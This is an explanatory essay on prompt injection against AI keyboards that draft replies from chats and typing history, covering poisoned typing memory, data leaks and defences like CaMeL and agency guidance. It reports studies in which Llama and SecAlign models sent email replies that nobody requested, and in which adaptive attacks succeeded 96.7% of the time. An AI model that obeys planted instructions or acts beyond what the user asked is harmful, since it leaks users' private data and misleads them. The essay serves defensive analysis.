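Willison (2025) considers a language model most dangerous when it combines private data, tools it can use and text from strangers. A keyboard that drafts replies from the screen and the user's typing history already has private data and text from strangers. It becomes much more dangerous if the maker also connects it to an agent that can use tools.

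Typing memory makes an attack harder to trace. Suppose a message in a group chat led Lena's keyboard to store the wrong address for her clinic. The address might first appear in a draft to Ana three weeks later, after the original message had disappeared. A keyboard such as HuoziIME, which stores facts automatically, would need to record whether each fact came from Lena's own typing or from someone else's message.

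### When reading the draft is enough

If Lena already knows what she wants to say, reading the draft is a good defence. She would notice if she asked for a polite refusal and got an acceptance, or if the keyboard inserted a link she had never seen.

Checking the draft is a poor defence when Lena relies on the model for a detail. Say the clinic's phone number is somewhere in a long group chat, and she asks the keyboard to write a message giving it to Ana. A draft with one wrong digit would look fine. To catch the mistake, Lena would have to find the original message, which is the work she wanted to avoid. A wrong digit in a bank account number could send someone's money to a stranger.

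A private fact from Lena's typing history, such as her biopsy, could also end up in a reply without her noticing. If the reply goes to the person who planted the instruction, they learn that fact.

Checking the model's output can't stop a leak that happens elsewhere. A Superhuman user could have checked every word of the summary while the assistant sent other emails to the attacker. A drafting tool that can't open links, load outside images or contact other services would avoid this problem.

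Highlighting details the user didn't type would help more if the keyboard also showed which message each one came from. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly recommends that developers have AI agents show where the key parts of their answers came from.

### What Google and the security agencies recommend

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote that guidance. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The guidance is for organisations that use AI agents, but most of its advice on prompt injection also makes sense for a keyboard that reads messages.

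One approach is to limit what the model can access. In a security account published on May 12 (Webster, 2026, *Google Details Security and Privacy Framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android*), Google says Gemini can work only in apps the user allows. A keyboard could similarly read only the message in the chat that Lena is answering. Fewer people could then influence the draft, but the sender of that message still could.

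The agencies also want developers to give a model a clear order of priority for instructions and have it take into account how trustworthy each source is. *PerceptFence* describes two ways to separate trusted text from the rest. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can give it less weight. The CaMeL system goes further by keeping outside text in a separate layer, where it can't control what the program does.

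CaMeL offers much stronger protection against unwanted actions, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem for a reply tool. Ana's message has to influence the reply for it to be useful. The system could stop her message from opening Lena's banking app, but it couldn't guarantee that every detail in the reply was true.

Another approach is to restrict the model's powers. David C, citing a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, writes that a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a keyboard from combining a stranger's message with Lena's typing history, since the stranger has no right to see that history. Personalized suggestions depend on combining the two, so Google would have to make the feature less personal, at least in chats with people Lena doesn't know.

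Google and the agencies both want a person to decide on riskier steps. Google says it designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. SafeBreach's work shows why the wording of that request matters, so the phone should display the exact action, amount and recipient in text that the model can't rewrite.

Google also says it is building new protections against prompt injection into Android for "when Gemini takes action on your behalf". It doesn't say whether they will cover Gboard, which drafts text without acting in other apps. It also gives no figures for how well the protections work.

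### How well the defences work

In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, explains that the company tests its office products by attacking apps such as Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and then off, and comparing the results. Gavish says that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions has made attacks succeed less often, but doesn't say how often they still succeed. The only percentage in the article is a 75% increase in the production of synthetic data for testing and training the defences.

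In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) independently tested two of Meta's attack detectors on 8,400 emails. Half the emails contained a claim of authority, such as that company policy already allowed the assistant to reply. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The test was harder than the one the detectors were built for, because none of the emails used the obvious phrases they look for. The detectors were also given only the email, not the user's request. They may still be useful against crude attacks, but the result shows that they help little when an attacker writes like an ordinary colleague.

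The researchers also compared a standard Llama model with a version called SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The user asked only for a summary, so neither model should have sent any replies:

| Emails | Llama sent a reply | SecAlign sent a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| With a claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |

The claims of authority made only a small difference. Both models often replied without permission even to neutral emails, and SecAlign, the safety-trained version, did so much more often. Neither model sent anything in response to a separate set of 4,300 cruder attacks. But when the researchers asked the models to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of these attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

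In another experiment, fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time. When a program kept revising the attacks to make their requests look legitimate, the success rate rose to 96.7%. A keyboard maker could therefore report an excellent result on a standard test even though a persistent attacker could fool its product.

These assistants could send email by themselves, so the figures don't predict how often a keyboard would produce a bad draft. The agencies' guidance is also cautious about screening the text a model receives. It says strong controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and it recommends several layers of protection because any one may fail.

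### Whether anyone can solve the problem

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. He advises them to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to be wary of products that promise to stop prompt injection. Gavish, whose job is to defend Google's products, agrees that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Schneier, a security expert, believes solving it will require new fundamental science.

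Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes a broad consensus among AI researchers that no reliable fix exists for such attacks. New cases keep appearing. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reported an attack that made xAI's chatbot reveal users' chats. The attack still worked when the article came out, although the researchers had told xAI about it in June. Earlier that week, another team had shown how to make Microsoft's Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox.

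Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can block every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, someone might email to ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should go ahead if that is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. An assistant that ignores all such statements will also ignore real approvals.

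The argument is informal and applies only when the assistant can't check the claim. An assistant with access to the company's records could look up the approval, but a keyboard usually can't. If a message says that the clinic has moved, the model can't verify this, and neither can Lena until she calls the clinic. Part of the problem is therefore ordinary lying, which fools people as well as models.

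Hidden instructions are different because Lena would never have agreed to follow them. A keyboard maker can't promise that its model will ignore every one, but it can choose where to use the model. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. A bad draft about dinner does little damage, but a wrong account number could cost someone their savings, so a keyboard could turn off drafting in banking apps. The iPhone already takes a similar approach by replacing third-party keyboards in password fields.
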